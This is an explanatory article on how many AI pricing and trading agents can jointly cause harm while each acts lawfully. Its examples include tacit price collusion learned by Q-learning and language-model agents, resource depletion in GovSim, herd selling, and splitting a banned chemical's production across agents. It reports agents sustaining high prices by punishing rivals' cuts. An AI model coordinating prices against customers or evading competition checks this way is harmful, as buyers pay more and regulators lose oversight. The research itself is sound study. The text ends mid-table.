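# Individually legal actions by many AI agents that add up to harmful coordination

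## How can lawful actions by many AI agents add up to harm?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions to pursue a goal with little human direction. Companies use agents to price goods, trade and negotiate with suppliers, and agents from different companies interact in the same markets. Each agent can act legally while their combined actions leave other people worse off. In the best-known case, prices rise without any agreement between competing sellers.

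Suppose two shops in a town sell similar kettles, and each has an agent set its prices, with instructions to earn as much profit as possible. Each shop is its agent's owner, meaning the person or organisation the agent acts for (legal writing says "principal"). Each agent reads the other shop's posted price several times a day and resets its own. The agents exchange no messages, and the shopkeepers never speak to each other. Over some weeks, both agents learn that the rival matches price cuts, which reduces both shops' profits, and that it often follows price rises. The price of a kettle settles well above its old level. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes a similar invented case among large sellers in an online marketplace.

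Suppose a kettle costs each shop €12, and each shop sells 60 kettles a day, minus two for every euro in its own price, plus one for every euro in its rival's price. When both shops charge €28, each sells 32 kettles and makes €512 a day. If one shop alone moves to €27 or €29, it makes only €510. So €28 is the competitive price, or Nash price, at which no firm gains in a single round by changing only its own price. A single company that owned both shops would charge the monopoly price, which maximises the joint profit of all the firms in a market. Here that is €36, at which each shop sells 24 kettles and makes €576 a day. If the two agents raise their prices from €28 to €36, each buyer pays €8 more and the town buys 16 fewer kettles a day.

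Human sellers can reach the same price by talking. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) starts with two merchants who meet in a tavern, consider raising their prices together and drop the idea because it is illegal. Going ahead would have been explicit collusion, which means that rivals agree, by communicating in any form, to fix prices or divide a market. The kettle agents engage in tacit collusion, in which rivals keep prices above the competitive level by watching and responding to each other, without communicating or agreeing. For more than a century, US law has worked on the assumption that banning such agreements will keep prices fair, but the kettle shops keep prices high without one.

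The two kinds of collusion may be harder to tell apart in software than among merchants. In their survey *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out that agents may communicate in forms very unlike human speech. Two agents can also act in step without communicating, because a common cause shapes them both. It is also hard to say what an intention to collude would be in a simple trading program.

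### How separate acts combine

Aggregate harm, such as higher prices, is harm that many actions cause together but none would cause alone. Separate actions can combine in at least three ways, only one of which requires the agents to notice each other.

The kettle shops' agents respond to each other's prices. Charging €36 is profitable for one shop only as long as the other charges a similar price, so the harm lies in the pattern of responses. Such patterns do not always lead to a profitable price. Hammond and colleagues describe two simple pricing programs on Amazon that reacted to each other in 2011 until both offered a biology textbook for $24 million. That case did no damage because the price was obviously absurd, whereas €36 looks like an ordinary price for a kettle.

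Agents can also cause harm without watching or responding to each other, as when each adds a little pollution to a total that is harmful only above a threshold. Imagine 40 factories on a river that can dilute 100 kilograms of a certain waste a day without harm to the fish. Each factory has a permit to discharge 3 kilograms a day, and under human managers most of them discharged less. Now every factory gives an agent the task of cutting disposal costs, and every agent uses the full permit. The river receives 120 kilograms a day and the fish die. No one can identify a single factory as the cause, because the river would still have received 117 kilograms if any one of them had discharged nothing. Reid and colleagues list this kind of harm, which results from many reasonable actions and has no decisive contributor to hold to account, among the gaps they leave to lawyers.

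GovSim, a simulation cited by Reid and colleagues, gives this worry some experimental support. In it, groups of language models share a resource that renews itself but can run out, in versions based on fishing, grazing and pollution. With neutral instructions, the models used up the resource quickly in most rounds, although they could have chosen a sustainable strategy. A simulated fishery is very different from a real one, and owners can instruct their agents to hold back. But owners who do so are at a disadvantage to those who don't. The study therefore focuses on rules that bind every participant, such as quotas, and presents voluntary restraint as unlikely to achieve much.

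In the remaining route to harm, many agents react to the same signal. Suppose a thousand savers each have an agent that manages their shares, and each agent will sell a company's shares if the price drops 5 per cent within an hour. A poor profit report causes that drop, and all the agents sell in the same minute. There are too few buyers, so the price falls another 20 per cent. Any one of those sales would have gone unnoticed on its own, and the agents need not have known about each other.

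The real example writers usually cite is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the US stock market lost roughly $1 trillion in 15 minutes and trading volume was almost eight times what it had been at the same time the day before. It is an imperfect example because, according to Hammond and colleagues, later studies concluded that high-speed trading programs did not cause the crash, though they contributed to it by exploiting temporary imbalances in the market. The episode still shows how little time people have to step in once automated traders move together.

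These mechanisms can combine in real markets, where a common reaction to one signal can start a chain of responses. Reid and colleagues imagine household agents that shop for insurance or electricity. One supplier cuts its price slightly, and a large population of agents switches to it at once. The supplier raises its price in response to the surge in demand. The agents then all move to the next-cheapest supplier, which also raises its price, and the cycle repeats.

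### Who owns the agents, and is the result unlawful?

These cases fall into four types, depending on whether the agents serve one owner or several, and whether their combined conduct is unlawful, or lawful but harmful. In all four, each individual act is lawful.

| | Combined conduct is unlawful | Combined conduct is harmful but lawful |
|---|---|---|
| Several owners | Rival shops' agents exchange messages and settle on €36. Either shop may charge €36 on its own; fixing the price jointly is illegal. | The kettle agents reach €36 by watching each other's prices, with no message and no agreement. |
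| One owner | An owner splits the making of a banned chemical among several agents. Each carries out one innocuous step. | A social network runs many moderation agents. Each filters unwelcome posts or promotes popular ones, and together they tilt users' political views. |

Both one-owner examples are based on ideas from Hammond and colleagues. The moderation example is hypothetical, and its place in the table is debatable because countries impose different duties on large platforms. The boundary between the two columns can also shift over time. Some forms of collusion between AI systems may be lawful today only because legislators wrote the existing rules with human conspirators in mind.

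In both cells of the top row, a kettle costs €36, so the customer's loss is the same. Only the cell where the sellers agreed on the price is a crime, because under US law coordinated pricing is illegal only if there was an agreement. This will seem odd to a reader who looks only at the harm, but it has an obvious merit for shopkeepers, who can't run a shop without looking at what competitors charge.

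Ownership matters practically as well as legally. A company that owns all the agents can inspect them, change their instructions and switch them off. When the agents belong to rival companies, each company can inspect and control only its own. Similarly, the owners of the 40 factories might all regret the dead fish, but none of them could have prevented the deaths alone.

However, it is not always clear how many owners there are. More than 1.5 million agents had registered on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but security researchers could find only around 17,000 human owners. Reid and colleagues warn that one party could present itself to a marketplace as many independent sellers and so evade its checks on competition. From outside, that arrangement would look like a case from the top row of the table, but it belongs in the bottom row.

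### Why the question arises now

Rivals have always watched each other's prices, and investors panicked together long before computers. The software need not be sophisticated. Quanta Magazine notes that the learning programs sellers use are often much simpler than the deep-learning systems behind modern AI. AI agents change how fast these interactions happen, how many there are and how closely the participants resemble each other.

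Speed is the easiest of these to observe. Major retailers already run pricing systems, from vendors such as Revionics, that change prices many times a day in response to competitors' live prices, without waiting for a person. In financial trading, competition pushes firms towards agents that act much faster than their human supervisors, so a harmful pattern can begin and end before anyone notices.

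Because software costs little to copy, an owner can start a thousand agents from one specification, and any flaw in the specification then appears in all of them. A thousand employees would make different mistakes, many of which would cancel out.

Agents with different owners can also be alike. Training a leading model is so expensive that few companies can do it, and Hammond and colleagues expect many agents to run on a small number of similar models. They add that newcomers have lately produced strong models more cheaply, which would weaken the effect. The two kettle shops may have bought agents from different vendors that run on the same model. Neither shop would know, because a company normally cannot see how a rival's agent is built. Agents with the same model are more likely to interpret a signal in the same way, which makes simultaneous selling more likely. They may also settle on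 the same price more easily.

Reid and colleagues consulted companies in several industries and found that, as of mid-2026, few were deliberately connecting agents to one another, and most public-facing agents worked within tight limits. Hammond and colleagues concede that most research on collusion between AI systems is either speculative or confined to simple settings. Both points are reasons not to make confident forecasts about large populations of agents. They matter less in the pricing case, which needs only two programs and two public price lists, with no deliberate connection between the agents.

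### Who gains

An AI agent's failure usually hurts its owner, who then has good reason to fix it, but collusion benefits owners at their customers' expense. The owners of the kettle agents earn €64 a day more at a price of €36 than they did at €28, so an owner who understood exactly what the agent was doing might well leave it alone.

The gains can also compound. Reid and colleagues describe experiments in which more capable agents secured clearly better terms when they negotiated with weaker ones. Some researchers extrapolate from this to a loop in which better deals bring in money, which buys computing power, which makes the agents more capable still. Nobody has yet observed the full loop in a market. Hammond and colleagues raise a related concern that collusion between well-equipped sellers could drive out firms in poorer regions and leave fewer firms in control of markets.

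Competition law exists to prevent one firm or a small group from controlling a market, and it does so largely by forbidding particular kinds of conduct, above all agreements between rivals. An owner whose agents do none of the forbidden things may end up with the same control without breaking the law. Making the agents better behaved does not obviously help. Hammond and colleagues argue that even capable agents that faithfully serve their owners can jointly produce disastrous results. Some researchers propose law-following AI, meaning agents designed to refuse illegal orders and avoid illegal means even when their owners would benefit. But the kettle shops' only order to their agents was to earn as much profit as possible, which is legal, so the agents would have no illegal order to refuse.

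## How can pricing agents keep prices high without agreeing to?

When two firms share a high price, either can earn more today by undercutting the other. If one kettle shop drops its price from €36 to €30 while its rival stays at €36, it sells 36 kettles instead of 24 and makes a profit of €648 that day instead of €576. For the high price to last, something has to stop the agents from making that cut. The rival may punish the cut by responding in a way that makes it unprofitable. Prices can also stay high without punishment, for instance because neither agent discovers that a cut would increase its profit.

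### When punishment keeps a price high

Suppose two firms each earn 10 a period at the high price. A firm that undercuts earns 16 in that period. Its rival then drops to the competitive price, and both firms earn 6 in every later period. Whether undercutting pays depends on how much the firm values later profit. Let w, which economists call the discount factor, be the weight the firm gives to profit one period ahead, so 10 next period counts as 10w today and 10 the period after counts as 10w².

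Keeping the high price is worth 10 + 10w + 10w² and so on, which adds up to 10/(1 − w). Undercutting is worth 16 now plus 6 in every later period, or 16 + 6w/(1 − w). The high price holds if

10/(1 − w) ≥ 16 + 6w/(1 − w).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − w) gives 10 ≥ 16 − 10w, so w ≥ (16 − 10)/(16 − 6) = 0.6. The top of the fraction is the one-off gain from undercutting, and the bottom is the drop in profit once the rival responds. For the kettle shops, the same calculation gives (648 − 576)/(648 − 512), or about 0.53.

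Faster repricing makes the condition easier to meet. Suppose a firm gives next year's profit a weight of 0.5. If firms change prices once a year, keeping the high price is worth 20 and undercutting is worth 22, so the firm undercuts. If they change prices monthly, the same firm gives next month's profit a weight of about 0.944, because 0.944 multiplied by itself 12 times is roughly 0.5. The high price holds because this weight is well above 0.6. The firm is no more patient, but a cut now brings extra profit for only a month before the rival responds. Even repricing twice a year is enough, since the weight is then about 0.71. For agents that read each other's prices several times a day, the weight is very close to 1.

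The condition shows that a high price can last once both firms charge it, but not how they come to charge it, and many different prices meet the condition. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) summarises the folk theorems, a family of game theory results showing that repeated competition can sustain any pair of prices that leaves each seller at least as well off as competitive pricing would. Sellers who can't talk have to guess which of these pairs to settle on. Competition authorities have been fairly relaxed about tacit collusion partly because they think people are bad at coordinating this way.

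### Q-learning

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, were the first to show clearly that pricing software can find such an arrangement by trial and error. They used Q-learning, a simple method that dates from 1989. A Q-learning agent keeps a table with one row for each situation it might face and one column for each action it might take. Each cell holds an estimate of the total profit, present and future, that will follow from taking that action in that situation. For a kettle agent, the situation could be the two prices that the shops charged yesterday, and the action is today's price. Every day the agent does the following:

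1. It finds the row for yesterday's prices.
2. It usually charges the price with the highest value in that row. Sometimes it explores, which means that it charges a random price, because it can't learn what a price is worth without trying it.
3. It observes the day's profit and the rival's new price.
4. It updates the cell it has just used. The new estimate is the day's profit plus the weighted value of the best cell in tomorrow's row, and the cell moves part of the way towards that estimate.

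Suppose the agent gives tomorrow's profit a weight of 0.9 and moves a cell 15 per cent of the way towards each new estimate. Both shops charged €36 yesterday. In that row the cell for €36 holds 5,760, the value of earning €576 a day for ever at that weight. The cell for €30 holds 5,800, so the agent charges €30 and makes €648. But the rival responds to cuts by dropping to the competitive price, and the best cell in tomorrow's row holds only 5,120. The new estimate for €30 is therefore 648 + 0.9 × 5,120 = 5,256, and the cell falls from 5,800 to about 5,718. That is less than 5,760, so the next time both shops have charged €36, the agent will normally charge €36 again. Its table records that profits tend to be low in the days after a cut, so the agent can learn to avoid cuts without any concept of a threat.

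Q-learning is guaranteed, under certain conditions, to find the best course of action for a single learner in a stable environment. The guarantee doesn't extend to two learners, because each one changes the other's environment as it learns, so researchers could only find out what they would do by running them.

### What Calvano and colleagues found

In the main experiment, two simulated firms with equal costs sold slightly different products. Each agent chose among 15 prices, ranging from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price, and remembered only the previous period. Its table therefore had 225 rows and 3,375 cells. The agents could not communicate, knew nothing about the market in advance and were not told to collude. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each of 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration rate. They stopped a session once neither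 agent's preferred prices had changed for 100,000 periods.

Profits settled 70 to 90 per cent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. For the kettle shops, that would mean roughly €557 to €570 a day each. Prices were almost always above the competitive level but rarely reached the monopoly price.

Calvano and colleagues looked for more evidence of collusion than high prices alone. Waltman and Kaymak had reported in 2008 that Q-learning agents held back output, which raises prices, but the effect was even larger when the agents had no memory and so could not punish anyone. Those agents may have failed to learn what was good for them. In Calvano and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, agents without memory priced almost competitively. Agents that gave little weight to the future did too. At a weight of 0.35, the profit gain fell from more than 80 per cent to 16 per cent,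 and some of that 16 per cent could come from the coarse list of prices. This fits the incentive condition, which puts the threshold for collusion in their market at a weight of about 0.4 if punishment is permanent.

The most direct evidence came from a forced price cut. After the agents had settled, the researchers made one undercut the other for a single period, then let both return to their learned strategies. The other agent cut its price in the next period, and prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The cut reduced the discounted profit of the agent that made it in more than 95 per cent of cases, typically by 3 to 4 per cent. After a small cut, both agents lowered their prices further before raising them again. This suggests punishment, because prices simply drifting back to a resting point would be unlikely to fall further first.

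These price wars were short, unlike the permanent one in the worked example. A permanent war would have been a poor strategy for the agents because both were still trying random prices, and any random low price would have started a war that never ended.

Adding firms weakened the effect without removing it. The average profit gain was 85 per cent with two firms, 64 per cent with three and 56 per cent with four. Collusion weakened most when a competitor entered and left the market at random. The gain then fell below 60 per cent, and cutting the price was profitable in a sizeable fraction of cases.

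### Do the results depend on the set-up?

An obvious objection is that the agents learn too slowly for real markets. With middling settings, they took 850,000 periods to settle, which is about eight years if a period lasts five minutes. No retailer would let a program experiment on its customers for that long. Calvano and colleagues accept that the time scale is an open issue, but they point out that profits began to rise long before the agents settled, and that firms can train software in a simulation before they use it.

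Training agents in advance has limited benefit, because each agent learns to coordinate with one particular partner. When the researchers paired agents that had trained with different partners, the profit gain dropped from 85 per cent to about 20 per cent. It then mostly recovered in less than a tenth of the original learning time, but that still took thousands of price changes. That delay is a much smaller obstacle in financial markets, where trades take place constantly, although the model would need substantial changes to apply there.

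Sceptics also object that the competing agents were the same kind of program. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) makes this point about most of the experimental literature, and adds that there is no evidence that Q-learning is widely used in commercial pricing. Calvano and colleagues chose Q-learning because it is simple, popular among computer scientists and related to more powerful methods, and they concede that coordination may be easier between programs of the same class. Competing shops may buy similar software, but it isn't safe to assume that they do.

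Researchers also dispute whether the high prices are collusion or a by-product of how the programs explore. In *Algorithmic Collusion*, Calvano's group distinguishes programs that explore mechanically, which Asker, Fershtman and Pakes had analysed, from programs that try prices at random, and argues that the random kind learns genuinely collusive strategies. A recent replication supports this view. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) forced a price cut on a Q-learning agent in the same pricing game, and its rival responded with a cut 1.3 times as large.

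The simplicity of the simulated market may be the more serious problem. A real shop might lower its price because its supplier has, and a rival that can't see the reason has to guess whether the shop is trying to take its customers. Calvano and colleagues did not test changes in cost or demand that affect one firm and last for some time, and they say such changes could make collusion harder to sustain.

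So the experiment is good evidence that simple agents can learn to punish, but weaker evidence that the agents shops use do so. Prices can also stay high without Q-learning or punishment.

### High prices without punishment

The simplest case is a fixed markup. Suppose each kettle shop's agent adds €24 to the cost of a kettle and ignores the other shop. Both charge €36. Either shop could make €72 more a day by cutting its price to €30, and its rival would not respond, but neither agent tries it. Tran and Yu found that small language models trained against copies of themselves learned rules like this, though their markups were close to the competitive level.

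Software can also arrive at €36 by underestimating how much its customers respond to price. A kettle shop loses two sales for every euro it adds to its price and gains one for every euro its rival adds. If the two prices tend to move together, software that ignores the rival's price will estimate that each added euro loses only one sale. The most profitable price under that estimate is €36. Calvano and colleagues call this possibility "collusion by mistake" and mention it in connection with revenue management systems that disregard competitors.

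Identical programs can make the mistake worse. Hansen, Misra and Pai studied pairs of identical algorithms with no random element. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues describe these pairs as exploring in lockstep. Both algorithms try a low price on the same day, so neither observes what happens when it alone charges less.

Chance can also bias learning. Tran and Yu ran Q-learning agents in a simulated financial market, where two informed traders can earn more jointly if both trade less. The agents held back almost as much as a cartel would. But when Tran and Yu forced one agent to trade more, it made money and the other did not react, although Q-learning had produced punishment in another market. Random noise had made large orders look worse than they were, so the agents had given up on them too early. The effect disappeared when the agents also updated their estimates for orders they had not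 placed.

In all of these cases an agent is missing an opportunity, but Brown and MacKay (2023) show in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* that prices can rise even when both firms respond sensibly, if one of them reprices faster. They collected hourly prices for allergy drugs from five large US online retailers between April 2018 and October 2019. Two retailers could change prices within the hour, one changed them daily and two changed them weekly. The fastest firms reacted to the slower ones' changes within about three days. For identical products, the daily retailer charged around 10 per cent more than the fastest retailers, and the weekly retailers around 30 per cent more.

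Brown and MacKay explain this pattern with a model of two firms. The slow firm knows that the fast firm will soon respond to any price it sets with whatever price is most profitable, usually a slightly lower one. A low price therefore wins the slow firm few extra customers, while a high price lets its rival charge more too. In their example, if both firms reprice at the same rate, both charge 1 and earn 1. If the fast firm can also reprice halfway through each period, the slow firm charges 1.2 and the fast firm 1.1, and they earn 1.08 and 1.21. If the fast firm can respond instantly, the prices are 1.5 and 1.25, and the profits are about 1.13 and 1.56. Both firms gain, so the slow firm has a reason not to catch up, and would even give up some profit to stay slow.

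Brown and MacKay estimate, using a calibrated model, that this kind of competition raised the five retailers' average prices by 5 per cent and their profits by 10 per cent. But the gap between fast and slow retailers could have other causes, such as more loyal customers at the slow ones. Higher competitive profits could also make collusion less likely, because they make punishment milder. If the profit under punishment in the worked example were 8 instead of 6, the weight needed to sustain the high price would rise from 0.6 to 0.75.

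When both firms have fast agents that follow preset rules, prices in the model can be even higher. If each agent charges 1 plus a third of its rival's price, both end up at 1.5, which is the collusive price in the example, and neither firm gains by changing its rule. It is debatable whether this involves punishment. The rival's response makes a price cut unprofitable, but the rule doesn't depend on past behaviour and never starts a price war. *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, a later paper by the same two economists, finds that one fast firm with a lasting rule can raise prices on its own, even if its rival cares only about immediate profit. Consumers can end up worse off than under full collusion.

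### Collusion without threats

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that prices can stay high even when every agent pursues its owner's profit and none can threaten a rival. In their model, one seller starts with a "no-regret" algorithm, which over time earns on average at least as much as the best single price would have earned. The other seller then chooses its own way of pricing. It can draw each price at random from a fixed set of odds, without looking at its rival.

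Suppose two sellers offer an item that costs nothing to make, and one buyer a day will pay up to €100 for it and buys from the cheaper seller. Competition would normally drive the price close to zero, but the second seller tosses a coin each morning to decide whether to charge €50 or €100. The first seller's algorithm can charge €49 and always make the sale, or charge €99 and make it half the time, for an average of €49.50 a day, so it learns to charge €99. The second seller then makes the sale on the days it charges €50, and averages €25 a day. The buyer pays €74.50 on average. The second seller's price doesn't depend on what the first seller charges, so it can't act as a threat, and the first seller's algorithm is only choosing the price that earns the most.

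More generally, if the first seller uses any no-regret algorithm and the second earns at least as much as it would from pricing at random, both receive a substantial share of what a monopolist would earn. If the first seller uses a stricter version of its algorithm, the second can set its odds so that neither would gain by switching to a different algorithm. High prices without threats are therefore not necessarily a mistake that better software would correct, although many economists had assumed they were. The model is narrow, with two sellers, fixed total demand and a first seller that keeps its algorithm whatever happens. If both sellers use the stricter version, the average price falls to the competitive level.

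### Why the cause matters in law

The kettle buyer loses just as much whether the shops' agents punish price cuts, add a fixed markup or misread demand. Economists disagree about whether to call all of this collusion. Calvano and colleagues use the word only for high prices sustained by reward and punishment, while others apply it to any price above the competitive level because the price is what harms consumers. MacKay and Weinstein (2022) argue in *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* that legal scholars have focused almost entirely on collusion and overlooked the harm that pricing algorithms can do in markets where firms compete.

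The cause of high prices affects whom a court should blame and what it should order. An agent that punishes price cuts behaves much like a member of a cartel, even if no one agreed to anything. A shop with a fixed markup does not respond to its rival, and shopkeepers have always been free to choose their markup. A rule against threats would not cover the coin-tossing seller, and probably not the fast retailer, but a rule against high prices as such would penalize the shop whose software made an honest mistake.

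Price records alone often can't separate these cases, because the cases differ in how a rival would respond to a price cut that nobody has made. Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities could also demand a firm's pricing program and test it in a simulated market, which they could never do with a human manager.

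## Do AI agents coordinate in experiments and in real markets?

### Petrol stations in Germany

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) carried out the first empirical study of its effect on competition. They did not know when each station adopted the software, so they inferred the date from structural breaks, meaning dates on which a station's pricing changed abruptly and stayed changed. For example, if a station has reset its price a few times a day for years and then suddenly resets it far more often, it has probably installed software. Most of the breaks fell around the time the software became widely available, as one would expect if the method works.

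Stations that buy software may also differ from stations that don't. For example, an owner might buy it because local business is picking up, in which case margins would have risen anyway. Assad and colleagues therefore used adoption by a chain's headquarters as an instrument, a statistical stand-in for the station's own choice. When headquarters adopts software, all its stations become more likely to use it, and the decision is unlikely to depend on conditions at any one station.

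Margins, the difference between a station's price and its costs, rose after adoption, but only at stations with local competitors. Where two stations shared a market, Assad and colleagues found that margins rose only if both adopted the software. If the software had only estimated demand better, it should also have helped stations with no competitors, or whose only competitor had no software. Clark and Ershov (2023), writing separately about the study in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, take the larger rise in margins in competitive markets as a sign that the software may have softened competition.

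The study is the best evidence that pricing software in everyday use can raise prices by changing how sellers compete, but it doesn't establish how the software did so. Two programs that punish price cuts would produce this pattern, and two that follow simple matching rules might too. Brown and MacKay's explanation for online retailers fits less well, because in their model one fast firm is enough to raise both firms' prices. The inferred adoption dates must also be wrong for some stations, although such errors usually make a difference look smaller than it is.

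### Language models that set prices

Unlike a Q-learning agent, a large language model is already trained when a shop starts to use it. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) tested whether such models would keep prices high from the start. They used the same simulated market as Calvano and colleagues and had GPT-4 set the price for each of two firms over 300 periods.

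In each period, an agent received its production cost, a hint about the highest sensible price, and up to 100 periods of both firms' prices and its own sales and profits. It also received the plans and insights it had written in the previous period, because a model otherwise retains nothing between calls. It was not told how demand depended on price or that its rival was a computer program. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

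Fish and colleagues instructed every agent to make long-run profit its top priority, without mentioning collusion or retaliation. They compared two versions of the instructions that differed only in a few lines. In the first, they warned the agent not to "take actions which undermine profitability". In the second, they suggested trying risky or aggressive options to gather data, and pointed out that pricing below the competitor usually leads to more sales. They ran each version 21 times.

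If a unit costs $1 to make, the competitive price in this market is about $1.47 and the monopoly price about $1.93. Both versions led to prices above the competitive level, but prices were much higher with the first. They sometimes exceeded even the monopoly price, and total profits came close to the monopoly maximum. When Fish and colleagues asked agents with the first version whether undercutting usually sells more, they consistently answered yes, so ignorance of this doesn't explain the difference. A shopkeeper could choose either wording without intending to collude.

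Fish and colleagues then looked for the reason in the agents' written plans. Only 239 of about 88,000 sentences mentioned a price war, but 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such sentences affect prices, the researchers rewound the runs to an early period, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars and deleted its insights. The agent's next price was about 4 cents higher on average. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by about the same amount. The plans therefore influence prices, although 4 cents is only about 5 per cent of the monopoly markup.

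The agents also partly followed each other's prices. When a rival's price was 10 cents lower in one period, agents with the first version charged about 1 cent less in the next, and agents with the second charged about 0.2 cents less. Fish and colleagues consider this consistent with reward and punishment.

High prices also appeared when demand varied at random, when one firm had a better product, and when the two firms used different kinds of agents. GPT-4 was old by the time the latest version of the paper appeared in August 2026, but Fish and colleagues report that the results also hold for GPT-5.2.

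### More sellers and different models

In most of these experiments, every seller runs the same program with the same goal. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) changed one condition at a time in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*. They used a version of DeepSeek-R1, an openly available reasoning model, and ran each combination of agents ten times for up to 1,000 periods. A run ended early if the agents' prices stayed within 5 per cent of each other for 100 consecutive periods.

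The researchers set each agent's patience by telling it in its prompt how much weight to give future profit. Two patient agents, with a weight of 0.95, settled at a price of $1.80, which is 22 per cent above the competitive price. Two agents that gave future profit no weight settled at the competitive price. A patient agent paired with an impatient one settled at $1.62, which is 10 per cent above the competitive price.

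That last result is higher than theory predicts. A seller that values only current profit should always undercut, and the high price should then collapse completely. In one typical run, the patient agent charged about $1.65 and the impatient one about $1.60. Under the demand formula, the impatient agent would have earned the most by charging about $1.55, but only about 1 per cent more than it did. Prices can evidently stay somewhat high because the gain from a further cut is too small for the agent to detect.

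Access to information mattered as well. In another treatment, one agent could see its rival's past prices and the other could not, and prices settled only 7 per cent above the competitive level. The earlier worked example, with profits of 10 at the high price, 16 for undercutting and 6 once the rival responds, shows why. Suppose the rival now detects a cut only with probability r. Undercutting brings an extra 6 today and, with probability r, costs 4 in every later period. The high price therefore holds if

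6 ≤ r × 4w/(1 − w), or w ≥ 6/(6 + 4r).

The required weight is 0.6 when the rival detects every cut, 0.75 when it detects half, and about 0.86 when it detects a quarter.

Adding sellers had a less regular effect. Keppo and colleagues report that prices were 36 per cent above the competitive level with three patient agents, 11 per cent with four and 3 per cent with five. But they measured all three percentages against $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, and the competitive price falls when more sellers enter. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) gives $1.33 for four sellers in the same kind of market. The table below uses the competitive price for each number of sellers, calculated from the demand formula.

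| Patient agents | Final price | Competitive price | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.80 | $1.47 | 22% |
| 3 | $2.00 | $1.37 | 46% |
| 4 | $1.63 | $1.33 | 23% |
| 5 | $1.51 | $1.31 | 15% |

Measured this way, four agents raised prices about as much as two did, although they took almost three times as long to settle. Three agents reached $2.00, the full monopoly price for three sellers. Five agents did not settle within 1,000 periods, and their figure is the lowest of their five prices in the last period. Keppo and colleagues conclude that sustained collusion fails with five sellers, which may be right, although customers still paid noticeably more than the competitive price.

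Keppo and colleagues also paired a language model with a Q-learning agent. The two never settled on a common price. At the end, the lower of their prices was 2 per cent above the competitive level if the Q-learner had stopped learning, and 8 per cent above it if the Q-learner was still adapting. The researchers attribute this to the Q-learner's inability to interpret the cooperative price patterns that a language model tries to establish. However, 1,000 periods is a very short time for a Q-learner, since Calvano and colleagues' agents took hundreds of thousands. The experiment shows that a language model and a Q-learner don't coordinate quickly, but not what they would do after longer play.

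Differences between language models did less to keep prices down. A larger and a smaller DeepSeek model reached prices 21 per cent above the competitive level, almost as high as those reached by two large models, with the larger model leading and the smaller following.

Lee's experiment tested this with models from different companies. Each market had four sellers, each run by Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5 nano or a DeepSeek Flash model. These were each company's cheapest models, with reasoning turned off or set to its minimum. Some markets had four copies of one model, some had two copies each of two models, and some had one copy of each model. Lee ran each of the 11 combinations 20 times, with 200 periods per run, using a shortened version of the first wording from Fish and colleagues.

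Four copies of the Claude model earned on average 79 per cent of the extra profit that a monopolist would make over competing firms. The figure was 72 per cent for Gemini and 24 per cent for DeepSeek. Having four sellers therefore does not guarantee competition. The GPT model's prices, by contrast, never settled. They averaged $2.62, above the $2.05 that a monopolist or cartel would charge, and so many customers stopped buying that profits fell below the competitive level.

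Some of the Gemini runs also show that high prices don't always mean successful collusion. Every Gemini agent opened at $3.00, and in 4 of the 20 runs all four agents stayed there. Each firm in those runs was earning less than half the competitive profit. According to the demand formula, if only one firm had cut its price to $2.00, it would have earned about 14 times as much in that period. Yet in their notes, the agents described the situation as a stable cooperative equilibrium that no firm had a reason to leave.

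Agents in mixed markets captured an average of 31 per cent of the monopoly gain, compared with 40 per cent in single-model markets, a gap that could be due to chance. The choice of models to combine mattered more. Two Gemini agents with two Claude agents captured 92 per cent, while one agent from each of the four models captured only 2 per cent. After correction for comparing seven mixed markets, only the 2 per cent result remains statistically significant, and only on one of Lee's two tests. Keppo and colleagues suggest policies to promote a variety of algorithms, but Lee's results give little reason to expect that variety alone will keep prices down.

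The seller that raised the price also gained less than its rival, so a court that looked for the firm that led prices up would not find the one that profited most. When Gemini and DeepSeek agents shared a market, Gemini charged $1.85 on average and DeepSeek $1.79. That 6-cent difference was enough to give the DeepSeek agents 87 per cent of the monopoly gain and the Gemini agents 59 per cent. Once prices had settled, when a rival undercut a Gemini agent, the agent lowered its own price in the next period only 22 per cent of the time.

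### Forcing a price cut

If Gemini agents usually ignore undercutting, it is doubtful that punishment keeps prices high in those markets. Forcing a price cut, as Calvano and colleagues did, is a way to find out. Tran and Yu force the cut in a copy of the market, so that they can compare it with the original:

1. They pause a running market and copy it, including each agent's history and notes and all the random draws still to come.
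2. In the copy, they force one agent to lower its price for one period. In the original, they change nothing.
3. They let both markets continue and compare the other agent's prices in the two.

Suppose both agents charge $1.81, and in the copy one of them has to charge $1.63. The rival's response is 1 if it then matches the whole cut by charging $1.63 in the copy while still charging $1.81 in the original, and 0 if it charges $1.81 in both. Without the original for comparison, a researcher couldn't tell whether the rival would have lowered its price anyway.

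A firm that considers only today's profit will also lower its price somewhat when a rival does, so a response above zero doesn't prove punishment. In this market, such a firm lowers its price by 0.29 to 0.44 times the rival's cut. Tran and Yu therefore look for a larger response, and for evidence that the cut was unprofitable for the rival. They checked this test on agents they had told to punish price cuts. One agent, based on the open model Qwen3-8B, lowered its price by 1.72 times the rival's cut, and the rival lost money by cutting.

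The clearest results come from Tran and Yu, who used reinforcement learning to train copies of a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, against different partners. This method makes a model more likely to repeat choices that earned more. Tran and Yu then paired each trained agent with a copy of itself and forced a 10 per cent price cut.

| Partner in training | Price when paired with a copy | Response to the cut | Does the cut pay? |
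|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | About the competitive price | None | Makes little difference |
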